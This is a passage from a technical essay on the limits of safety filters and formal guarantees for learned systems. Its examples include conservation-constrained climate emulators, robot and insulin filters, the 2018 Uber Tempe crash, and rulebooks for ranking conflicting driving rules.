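Newer systems have come close to meeting the criterion. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports 98.5% on the same kind of shifted test, using networks of simple units that repeatedly update one another. A single short attempt solved only about half the puzzles. Running 2,048 longer attempts in parallel raised this to 97%, and adding random noise raised it to 98.5%. The remaining 1.5% error rate still does not meet the criterion, but it shows that neural methods can improve on AKOrN's 10.5%.

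Other networks already have error rates well below 1% when the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy after training on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports only four wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts. When that model ran out of time, it gave no answer, which is much safer than giving a wrong one. Kong and colleagues argued that extra computation gives a network no way to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The *Lattice Deduction Transformers* result, like AKOrN's use of energy, suggests that networks can often distinguish them, though without proof.

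Some of these models still fail under a different kind of shift, a change in grid size. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a trained model solved none of the 16 × 16 or 25 × 25 Sudoku puzzles. It filled in about 52% of the cells correctly on the 16 × 16 grids, well above chance, but a grid with about half its cells wrong is not a usable solution. A conventional solver needs only the new grid size, though it may take much longer to finish.

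Kong and colleagues also cite a score of 33% for the language model GPT-5 on a set of difficult Sudoku variants. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) later tested GPT-5.2 on logic puzzles of 20 kinds. At its high reasoning setting, the model solved 62 of 300 puzzles with one strategy and 11 of 30 with another that cost about seven times as much per attempt. Both models are well behind the best ones of December 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. A language model that can run code can also write and use a Sudoku solver. Kong and colleagues would accept this as symbolic integration if the system always called the solver and the model could not override the solver's answer.

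Their best remaining argument is that a model that is right 99.9% of the time gives its user no proof that a particular answer is correct. For Sudoku, a program can provide that proof in less than a millionth of a second, while the network takes about a hundredth of a second to produce the answer. If an answer fails the check, a solver can take over. On the shifted puzzles, 89.5% of AKOrN's answers would pass.

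*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives some idea of how much such a check helps a strong model. Its system generates several candidate answers to each puzzle. On a sample of 3,072 puzzles, it solved 99.95% when it used a certificate to choose which candidate to return, and 99.65% when it relied on the model's own choice. That is a sevenfold difference in errors, though the two versions also used different search settings.

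Passing the check proves that a Sudoku answer is right, but most requirements in safety-critical work allow many answers, as the conservation laws of physics do. A driving command that passes a collision check, for example, may still take the car to the wrong address.

### Climate models in a warmer world

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds. Simulating the clouds in detail is slow, so researchers train neural networks, called emulators, to imitate a detailed simulation. An emulator can be accurate on average and still create energy or water from nothing. In a simulation that covers decades, the false energy could exceed the warming effect of the greenhouse gases the model is used to study.

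*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes an emulator with four built-in conservation laws, covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation. The network predicts all but four of the more than 200 outputs, and fixed layers calculate those four from the conservation equations. The training data came from a year of simulated weather on a planet covered by ocean. To test the emulator on an unfamiliar climate, the researchers warmed the planet's surface by 4°C. The warmer air could hold roughly 30% more water vapour, so the hottest and wettest places had conditions absent from the training data.

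The table gives mean squared errors, and mean squared violations of the conservation laws, in the same units.

| Method | Error, original climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, original climate | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 149 | 350 | 91 | 270 |
| Soft penalty | 151 | 370 | 38 | 250 |
| Built-in conservation | 152 | 360 | About 0.000000001 | About 0.000000001 |

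The built-in laws held as exactly in the warmer climate as in the original one. The soft penalty had reduced violations by more than half in the original climate, but almost all of that benefit disappeared in the warmer one. With a much heavier penalty, which devoted 99% of the training objective to conservation, the violation still rose from 3 in the original climate to 420 in the warmer one. This supports the main objection to soft constraints, that they are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs.

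The guarantee does not cover accuracy. The error more than doubled for all three networks, and the one with built-in conservation did slightly worse than the one with no constraints. Four equations leave most of the outputs unconstrained, so those outputs can still be wrong. For example, an emulator can put too much heat near the ground and too little higher up while the total energy still balances.

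How a designer enforces the laws can also affect accuracy. Errors in the other outputs accumulate in the four calculated ones. If a column has 30 levels that count equally, and the network's errors on 29 of them are independent and equally large, the error in the thirtieth is about 5.4 times as large. Training reduces this effect because it also penalizes errors in the calculated outputs, but Beucler and colleagues still found larger errors at the calculated levels.

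The choice of which levels to calculate made almost no difference in the original climate. In the warmer one, the version that calculated the heating at the top of the atmosphere had an error of about 500, compared with 360 for the standard version, which calculated it at the bottom. Both versions obeyed the conservation laws almost perfectly. A designer could not have used the laws or the data from the original climate to decide which version to prefer.

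The published version, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021), reports that building in conservation raised average error by at most 3% under the original conditions. It also improved predictions of the combined heating and moistening in the energy equation, though not of the separate quantities that make it up. For warmer climates, the paper concludes that "obeying conservation laws does not guarantee the ability to generalize well" far from the training data, and gives the tropics as an example.

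Earlier studies of simple fluid flows found that physical constraints improved predictions under new conditions. Beucler and colleagues suggest that the number of variables may explain the difference. A conservation law can rule out most wrong answers in a system with few variables, but the emulator has more than 200 outputs, and four equations rule out very few.

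## What happens when the system's sensors or its model of the world are wrong?

So far the inputs have been correct, even when they were unfamiliar. In practice, a safety filter works from an estimate of the machine's state, which comes from sensors, and from a model of what each action will do. Its proof shows that

h(estimated state) ≥ 0

but harm happens in the world, and avoiding it requires

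h(true state) ≥ 0

The first implies the second only if the estimate is close enough to the truth and the machine responds as the model predicts.

Suppose the engineers who designed the braking filter described earlier assumed that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres. The filter first requires braking when the car is 82 metres from an obstacle, which is too late. If the car braked only as hard as the filter required, up to the limit set by the ice, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 11 m/s, or 24 mph. The car could detect that it was slowing less than it should, but only after it had started to brake.

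A wrong sensor reading can do the same kind of damage. Suppose a rule forbids an insulin pump from giving a dose when the patient's glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). The true level is 60, but a faulty sensor reads 150, so the rule permits a dose. If one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a unit meant to bring it down to 100 will push it towards 10. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) begins at about 54.

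### A proven filter on unfamiliar maps

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested a filter with a proof of safety on maps that became steadily less like the training maps. The paper concerns a four-legged robot that has to cross a space full of obstacles. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second. The filter then takes these steps:

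1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in 120 directions. The filter treats each measurement as a point on an obstacle.
2. The filter predicts the robot's path if its commanded speeds fell to zero, which is the backup manoeuvre. It checks the distance to all 120 points at 20 moments over the next four seconds, making 2,400 checks.
3. It combines the results into a single number that is never larger than the smallest safety margin.
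4. It uses this number as h in the barrier condition and moves the proposed command to the nearest one that meets the condition.

Cinun and Hu prove that, under this model, a robot that starts in the safe set never leaves it. On the training maps, the simulated robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs. They then tested it on three new maps. The first had more obstacles and swapped the start and the goal, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of new shapes and sizes with even tighter gaps. They also ran a real robot 30 times on each of two layouts. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

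| Method | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Real map 1 | Real map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Filter without a backup manoeuvre | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| SAFTER's filter with a cruder training signal | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the simulations, SAFTER never ran out of time, so every failed run ended with the robot hitting an obstacle, touching the boundary wall or falling over. Nearly 39% of runs on the least familiar map failed in one of these ways.

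The theorem applies to a simplified model of the robot, so the failures do not contradict it. In the model, the robot is a shape that moves at exactly the commanded speed. If it is moving at its top speed of 2 m/s and the commands start to fall to zero, it stops within 25 centimetres. A real robot with legs may take longer. The filter leaves some room for this by keeping obstacles about 24 centimetres from the robot's body and requiring another 60 centimetres at the end of the backup manoeuvre. But the theorem does not cover falls, because the model has no legs.

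The theorem also assumes that the filter works continuously. The actual filter updates ten times a second, and a robot at top speed travels 20 centimetres between updates. The filter checks the backup manoeuvre only at points 0.2 seconds apart, so the predicted path could touch an obstacle between two of them.

The scanner adds its own errors. Its beams are 3 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 26 centimetres at its maximum range of 5 metres. It also cannot detect objects hidden behind obstacles. Cinun and Hu exclude these objects and arbitrary scanner noise from the guarantee. They also assume that a permitted command always exists, which may not be true in a tight gap. They do not report how many failures each of these problems caused.

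The robot with no filter did far worse on every map, so a filter may still be very useful where its proof does not strictly apply. However, this comparison also includes the effect of training, because SAFTER's network learned with the filter on. On the training maps, turning the filter off after training reduced success only from 99.7% to 95.1%. Cinun and Hu do not report this test on the unfamiliar maps.

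The last row of the table shows that success still depends heavily on the network. Cinun and Hu used the same filter but trained the network as if the filter passed its commands through unchanged. On the least familiar map, this robot succeeded less often than the one with no filter. If the simulated robot had met the theorem's assumptions, neither robot with the filter would have hit an obstacle, although either could still have fallen or failed to arrive.

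### An insulin filter for unfamiliar patients

A model of the world can also be wrong because people differ. Two patients with the same glucose reading may respond very differently to the same dose of insulin. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight "safe" reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. These algorithms try to keep the average amount of unsafe behavior below a limit during training, so they allow individual violations even under familiar conditions.

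The study tested eight algorithms on three kinds of treatment and three age groups, for a total of 72 settings. In each setting, the software learned from a single simulated patient and then treated nine others. It recommended insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient could accept or ignore. Kwon and colleagues measured how much of the time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL and calculated a risk score that counts low glucose more heavily than high glucose.

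Seven of the eight algorithms met both safety targets on the training patients (more than 80% of time in range and a risk score below 5), but none met both on the new patients. Time in range for those seven fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74% and 78%. The eighth algorithm achieved less than 40% of time in range on both groups.

Adding a filter improved most of these results. For patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, it raised time in range by 13.5 and 14.2 percentage points with two of the stronger algorithms, to 95% and 93%. For type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points and the other two did slightly worse. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose with every algorithm, but glucose levels became more variable with three of them.

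This filter has two parts, which offer very different assurances. The first is a fixed rule that blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates when the glucose reading is below 60 mg/dL. As long as the software applies this rule as an override, the guarantee holds for every patient and doesn't depend on any forecast, but it still depends on the sensor. If the true level is below 60 and the sensor reads 150, the rule won't trigger.

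The second part is a neural network that forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the most likely doses. If a forecast falls below 80 or rises too high, the filter makes that dose less likely by subtracting a penalty from the logarithm of its probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the software would choose a risky dose 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. With a penalty of 5, the weight of the risky dose falls to 0.9 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.006, while the weight of the safe one stays at 0.1. After rescaling, the software chooses the risky dose about 6% of the time. No finite penalty can reduce this to zero, so the second part cannot rule out dangerous doses.

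Kwon and colleagues prove a bound for doses that pass the forecast check. If the network overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a given probability, then a dose whose forecast stays above 80 mg/dL keeps true glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. But the theorem assumes that the forecasts are this accurate, and a new patient may respond in ways that make them wrong. Although the average error in simulation was less than 3 mg/dL, Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts invalid.

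They also switch the forecasts off when the reading is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise there made the filter recommend carbohydrates too often. In this range neither part of the filter acts, so the original software decides alone. Low glucose begins at 70, so the range includes readings where the patient is already in some danger.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a separate filter that used only fixed rules, and it often did worse than no filter. It gave large doses for high glucose, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which raised glucose again. The forecasts therefore probably produced much of the improvement, even though the fixed rule provides the only firm guarantee. The study took place entirely in simulation, so the size of the benefit for real patients is unknown.

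### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The Uber crash mentioned earlier shows how software can misjudge a danger that its sensors have detected. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo operated by Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and an operator sat behind the wheel, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

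The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The NTSB reconstructed how the software then interpreted the measurements.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
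| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the object was moving steadily across the road. It either treated the object as stationary or assumed it would travel along its lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do.

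Investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report adds that the software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres. A rule requiring the car to always be able to stop for anything in its path would not have helped, because the software placed the woman outside that path until 1.5 seconds before impact. By then the car was too close to stop within its braking limits.

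Uber's design then caused a further delay. When the software identified an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system might have served as an independent backup controller, but it was designed to switch off when Uber's system was being tested.

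Uber's system had no formal proof of safety, but a filter with a valid proof would face the same problem if it relied on the same predictions. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

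### Margins for errors of known size

If engineers know how large a sensor error can be, they can design the filter to allow for the worst case. The robot in the earlier example must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and its speed limit is 0.5(d − 2) m/s, where d is its distance from the obstacle in metres. At a measured distance of 12 metres, it may travel at up to 5 m/s. If the measurement could be wrong by up to 1 metre, the obstacle may be only 11 metres away, so the limit falls to 4.5 m/s.

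Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extended this idea to a wide class of machines. In simplified form, their condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh + ε × (L₁ + L₂ × size of the action)

The filter calculates h and its rate of change from an estimate of the state, which can be wrong by at most ε. L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly such an error can affect the calculation. In the robot example, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is zero, which gives the limit of 4.5 m/s. L₂ matters when the effect of an action depends on the state. A larger action then needs a larger margin, because a wrong estimate also makes the action's effect less certain.

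Dean and colleagues proved that any suitably smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the machine in the safe set, and demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

The proof also assumes that the error never exceeds ε and that each measurement corresponds to only one possible state. If a network estimates the state from camera images, engineers have to get the bound ε from data, and snow or glare could make it wrong. The second assumption fails when a parked lorry hides a child, because the camera may record the same image whether or not the child is there.

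A large margin can also leave the filter with no permitted action. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often handle this by letting the filter violate the condition but penalizing violations heavily. The filter can then always choose an action, but it no longer guarantees that the condition holds.

Some errors are too large for a margin to be practical. In the insulin example, the sensor read 90 mg/dL too high. To allow for an error of that size, a rule meant to block insulin when glucose is below 70 would have to block it at every reading below 160. The target range runs from 70 to 180, so the pump could do little to treat high glucose.

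Margins can cover errors in the model of the machine in the same way. Engineers could assume braking of 2 m/s², as on the icy road, in all weather. At 20 m/s, the car would then have to stay at least 102 metres from any obstacle. At 42 metres from an obstacle, it could travel at no more than about 12.6 m/s, whereas a filter that assumed dry roads would allow 20 m/s. Even this larger margin would be too small on ice more slippery than the engineers expected.

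Another approach is to build an estimator whose errors have a proven limit. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, point out that most controllers with safety proofs assume access to the true state. Their method trains an observer, which is software that runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and uses sensor readings to correct it. They use HardNet's projection to make the observer satisfy a stability condition. The condition implies a bound of this form:

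error in the estimate ≤ starting error, which shrinks over time + K₁ × error in the control signal + K₂ × error in the sensor readings

Engineers can calculate the constants K₁ and K₂ from the condition, and a filter with a margin could then use the resulting bound as its ε. However, the observer also learns its model of the machine from data, and the projection enforces the condition only for the learned model. The guarantee holds for the real machine only if that model is accurate enough. Bae and colleagues also assume that engineers know which sensor reading each state would produce, which is reasonable for a speedometer but very demanding for a camera.

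### Filters over sets of possible states

A margin covers states close to the estimate, but a perception error can make the estimate completely different from the machine's true state. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) designed a filter that tracks several possible states and how likely each one is. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which the software cannot observe the true state directly.

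In one test, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. Engineers first collect labelled images and count how often the network reports each position when the aircraft is in each true position. They cannot get exact error rates from a limited number of images, so they calculate a range for each rate. The filter then uses these ranges to update its probabilities after each image.

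The paper works through an example with two possible states, which can stand for an aircraft on the line or off it. Before the next image, the probability that the aircraft is on the line is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports "on the line". It makes this report with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the aircraft really is on the line, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is not. The lowest updated probability comes from the least favourable values in each range:

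(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The most favourable values give a probability of 0.87. If going straight ahead is safe only on the line, the filter uses the lower figure. It would allow the action if engineers required a probability of at least 0.5, but block it if they required 0.6.

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration cases and new ones are exchangeable, and a filter based on it can break this assumption by changing which positions the aircraft visits. Scarbro and Mangal's method avoids this problem because it estimates error rates separately for each position. The rates remain valid if the aircraft visits some positions more often than before, but they can become wrong if fog or a dirty lens makes the network misread a particular position more often.

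The method also requires a finite list of states and an exact model of how the machine moves between them. Under these assumptions, and with high probability over the choice of training images, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least

(β × γ)ᴴ

Here β is the probability engineers require before the filter allows an action, and γ is the lowest probability that an action suited to the true state keeps the machine safe for one more step. In the tests γ was 1. Even with β at 0.95, the strictest setting in the study, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 99%, engineers would have to set β at about 0.9995.

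The next table compares this filter with a simpler one that treats the measured error rates as exact. Obstacle is a simulated grid world with 50 states but only three possible observations, so the software often has little information about its position. A run counts as stuck if the filter blocks every action. For each filter, the researchers chose the setting that led to the fewest failures.

| Test and filter | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
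|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, exact error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Runway, ranges of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle, exact error rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle, ranges of error rates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On the runway, the more cautious filter had fewer failures and slightly more safe finishes. In the grid world, it also reduced failures but more than halved the number of safe finishes because it got stuck so often. Getting stuck may be acceptable for a vehicle that can stop, but not for a machine that has to keep moving, which still needs an action to take when the filter blocks them all.

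In a separate runway test with different perception data, a conformal filter failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the range-based filter failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The range-based filter's calculations were also too slow for the two largest of the four test problems, one of which had only 82 states, far fewer than a car in city traffic has.

A filter of this kind could in principle have helped in Tempe. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and a filter that considered every plausible label might have slowed the car. But the list of possibilities would have had to include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, because checking every state on the list guarantees safety only if the true state is on it.

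### Handing over on unfamiliar inputs

Another remedy is to stop using the learned model when an input looks unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, control passes to a backup controller or a person. Setting a margin requires engineers to know how large the model's error might be, but using a detector does not. However, the detector must give unfamiliar inputs high scores early enough for the handover to work.

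Choosing the threshold is difficult because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 100, so roughly ten out of eleven handovers will be unnecessary. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs. Uber tried to manage the same trade-off in emergency braking with its one-second pause.

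A detector can also fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Singh and colleagues' robot arm abstained less often once the noise exceeded the calibrated range, apparently because the network that scored the risk had not learned to recognise the new danger.

A wrong input can also look normal. A glucose reading of 150 is ordinary, so a detector that checks one reading at a time would not flag it. Comparing the reading with earlier ones could reveal the error if the sensor fails suddenly, since a jump from 65 to 150 within a few minutes is suspicious. The detector could also compare it with a reading from a second sensor, but this works only if the two sensors do not fail together.

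A simpler safeguard is to restrict where and in what conditions a machine may operate. Uber's software could drive only on routes the company had already mapped, and Uber did not allow testing in heavy rain or snow. The Tempe crash happened on a mapped route in clear weather, so neither restriction prevented it. A detector that looked for inconsistency over time would have had a better chance of catching the error, because the software changed its label for the same object repeatedly within a few seconds.

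Even a correct alarm helps only if the backup controller is safe in the conditions that triggered the alarm. On ice, for example, a backup controller that brakes hard may rely on the same wrong assumption about grip as the main filter. Slowing down before the car reaches the ice would be safer, but that requires a detector that can recognise ice from a distance.

A human backup has to be paying attention. Uber relied on the operator to take over in an emergency, but the system gave no alert when it began the one-second pause. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB also criticised Uber for having earlier removed a second operator from its test cars.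 After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

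## What if the written requirement is wrong, incomplete or impossible to meet?

Even with perfect sensors and an exact model of the machine, a filter can only enforce the rule people wrote. A rule can leave out something important, measure the wrong thing, be wrong in unusual conditions, or conflict with another rule. In each case, the machine can cause harm or fail to do its job even if the proof is valid.

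### Incomplete rules and proxies

The robot in the earlier examples may approach an obstacle at no more than 0.5(d − 2) m/s when it is d metres away. A robot that never moves obeys this limit everywhere but does no useful work.

The obvious remedy is to require progress as well, but the two rules can conflict. Suppose the robot must also move towards the obstacle, which stands in front of its goal, at 1 m/s or more. Both rules can hold only if 0.5(d − 2) is at least 1, so d must be at least 4. Closer than 4 metres, no speed satisfies both rules, so the feasible set is empty and a projection layer has nothing to project onto.

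Other rules are proxies. Software cannot measure "do not injure anyone" before it acts, so engineers use something it can measure, such as a minimum gap. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, require the gap between a car and a pedestrian to be at least

d₁ + η₁ × speed

where the engineers choose the constants d₁ and η₁ from experience. The gap grows with speed because a fast car is more dangerous at the same distance.

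Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement of harm in normal situations but stop matching it once software optimises against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, one-metre gaps between cars and pedestrians may lead to few injuries because human drivers usually slow down when they pass that close. A planner that minimises journey time subject to a fixed one-metre gap will pass at exactly one metre without slowing down.

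A fixed gap also gives no guidance once a collision is unavoidable. The gap is zero whether the car hits someone at 5 m/s or 10 m/s, but it has four times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies instead. A car that minimises this quantity brakes even when it cannot stop in time, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do. Kinetic energy is still a proxy for harm, because the same impact can bruise one person and kill another, and it doesn't count a cyclist who swerves and falls without being touched.

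### False rules and conflicting rules

Censi and colleagues describe a car that is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop and can avoid a crash only by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane. "Never cross a solid line" is a good rule for most of a journey, but as a hard constraint it would force this car to hit the obstacle, and more training could not change that.

Engineers could add an exception for a blocked lane, but they would then have to define "blocked". A broken-down lorry, a van unloading for a minute and a queue at a red light may look alike for the first few seconds.

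Rules can also conflict when each is reasonable by itself. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a pedestrian walks into a car's lane, and the car cannot follow all three of its rules: avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed limit. The rules are compatible on an empty road, so engineers who check them only there will miss the conflict.

### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues describe how cars at nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked, handled conflicts between rules. They turn each rule into a function that gives a route a score of zero if it obeys the rule and a higher score the worse the violation. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds spent above the limit. They then rank the rules in what they call a rulebook. If the ranking is complete, the software compares two routes by finding the highest-ranked rule on which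 their scores differ and choosing the route with the lower score on that rule.

One of their examples has four routes for a car with an obstacle in its lane:

| Route | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

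Suppose getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short route ranks lowest. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, the car takes route B and passes close to it. If keeping clear ranks higher, the car takes route C and crosses the lane line. The mathematics works equally well for both rankings, so people have to choose, and the better choice may depend on whether the obstacle is a crate or a person climbing out of a car.

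Published rankings rely on the same kind of judgement. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks collision avoidance first, solid lines second and dashed lines third, in line with common traffic laws. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) calls it natural to break the rules about dotted lines and direction of travel, but says "a solid line should not be crossed". It ranks the dotted-line rule above the direction rule, so a car passing two nearby obstacles stays on the wrong side of the road between them instead of weaving.

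The ranking can also determine who gets hurt. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. This protects the company from blame, but it may not minimise injuries. Ideally, they write, national regulations based on public debate would set such priorities.

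If engineers rank the rules and the software compares every possible route, they can guarantee that the car breaks a rule only when every route that obeys it does worse on some higher-ranked rule. But the ranking is strict. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the software always rates a route that keeps the full gap from a parked car above one that passes a centimetre too close, even if keeping the gap means driving a kilometre in the wrong lane. Weighted penalties would allow a more sensible trade-off here, but enough small benefits could then outweigh a serious violation.

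### A ranking that its designers overruled

Xiao and colleagues built a controller that relaxes rules in order of rank. Their eight rules cover the gaps to pedestrians, parked cars and moving cars, staying on the road and in the lane, maximum and minimum speeds, and comfort. The controller takes these steps:

1. It looks for a way to drive that satisfies every rule.
2. If there is none, it allows violations of the lowest-ranked rule, the minimum speed, but adds a penalty to keep them small.
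3. If that fails, it relaxes the next group, lane keeping and comfort, and continues up the ranking until it finds a solution.

The controller never relaxes the car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking. In the first simulated scenario, with a parked car, a moving car and a pedestrian, it could not satisfy all eight rules, so it drove below the minimum speed and obeyed the other seven.

In the third scenario, someone had just got out of a parked car. The controller again relaxed only the minimum speed, and the car stopped behind the parked one. Stopping was correct under the ranking, but Xiao and colleagues thought it might be undesirable. When they relaxed lane keeping and comfort by hand, the car drove around the parked one.

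By the paper's definition, driving around the obstacle was worse than waiting, because it broke the lane-keeping rule, which ranked above the minimum-speed rule. The paper also proposes a test that fails any route if the software can find a better one, which would fail the route the paper preferred. The paper could have ranked minimum speed above lane keeping, but the car might then leave its lane whenever slowing down would have been enough.

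### Handing over or stopping

A system that finds no permitted action can hand control to a person, but that person then faces the same conflict with less time to think. Engineers also have to decide how early to hand over, and the person may not be paying attention. In the 2018 Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, the operator was not watching the road.

Stopping is simple, but it is safer in a car park than on a motorway or a railway crossing. Whoever makes stopping the default has judged it less dangerous than breaking any of the other rules.

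Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that a self-driving car follow a full set of rules in the situations its engineers specified and a smaller core set everywhere else. Someone still has to choose the core rules, which amounts to ranking the rules in two levels.

### Do specifications exist?

Mike Dodds makes a more general objection in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). Galois does formal verification, so Dodds is not hostile to the method. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it proves a piece of software correct within a year. If the software is GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), humanity can probably do it at enormous expense. It will fail if the aliens choose a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a correct browser is.

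Dodds argues that most systems lack a precise and coherent specification, and that there is reason to think nobody can write one. The most useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (which read structured data) and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) have specifications like this, and they are also the main successes of formal verification. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative group. Most other systems have many informal specifications instead, including manuals, slide decks and the existing behaviour of the software.

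Driving as a whole fits the description badly. Drivers disagree about what counts as reasonable, local customs differ, and the system includes everyone on the road. But individual rules can fit it well. For example, "a traffic light is never both red and green" is simple, concerns only the vision model's output labels, and would still apply if the network were completely redesigned.

Dodds himself gives an example of a useful partial specification. The compiler for the programming language Rust checks that a program written in the language's safe form cannot make memory errors, such as reading data it has already deleted. The program may still do the wrong thing, but it won't have this type of fault. Partial rules for learned models can similarly remove known hazards.

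Writing rules down can also expose disagreements early. Xiao and colleagues found in a simulation that their ranking of rules made a car wait behind a parked one. If they had only trained a network on examples of good driving, they might not have noticed that their priorities were inconsistent until a real car got stuck. However, someone has to test the rules on awkward cases to find such problems, and a partial specification doesn't address hazards that nobody has thought of.

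### Guaranteed safe AI

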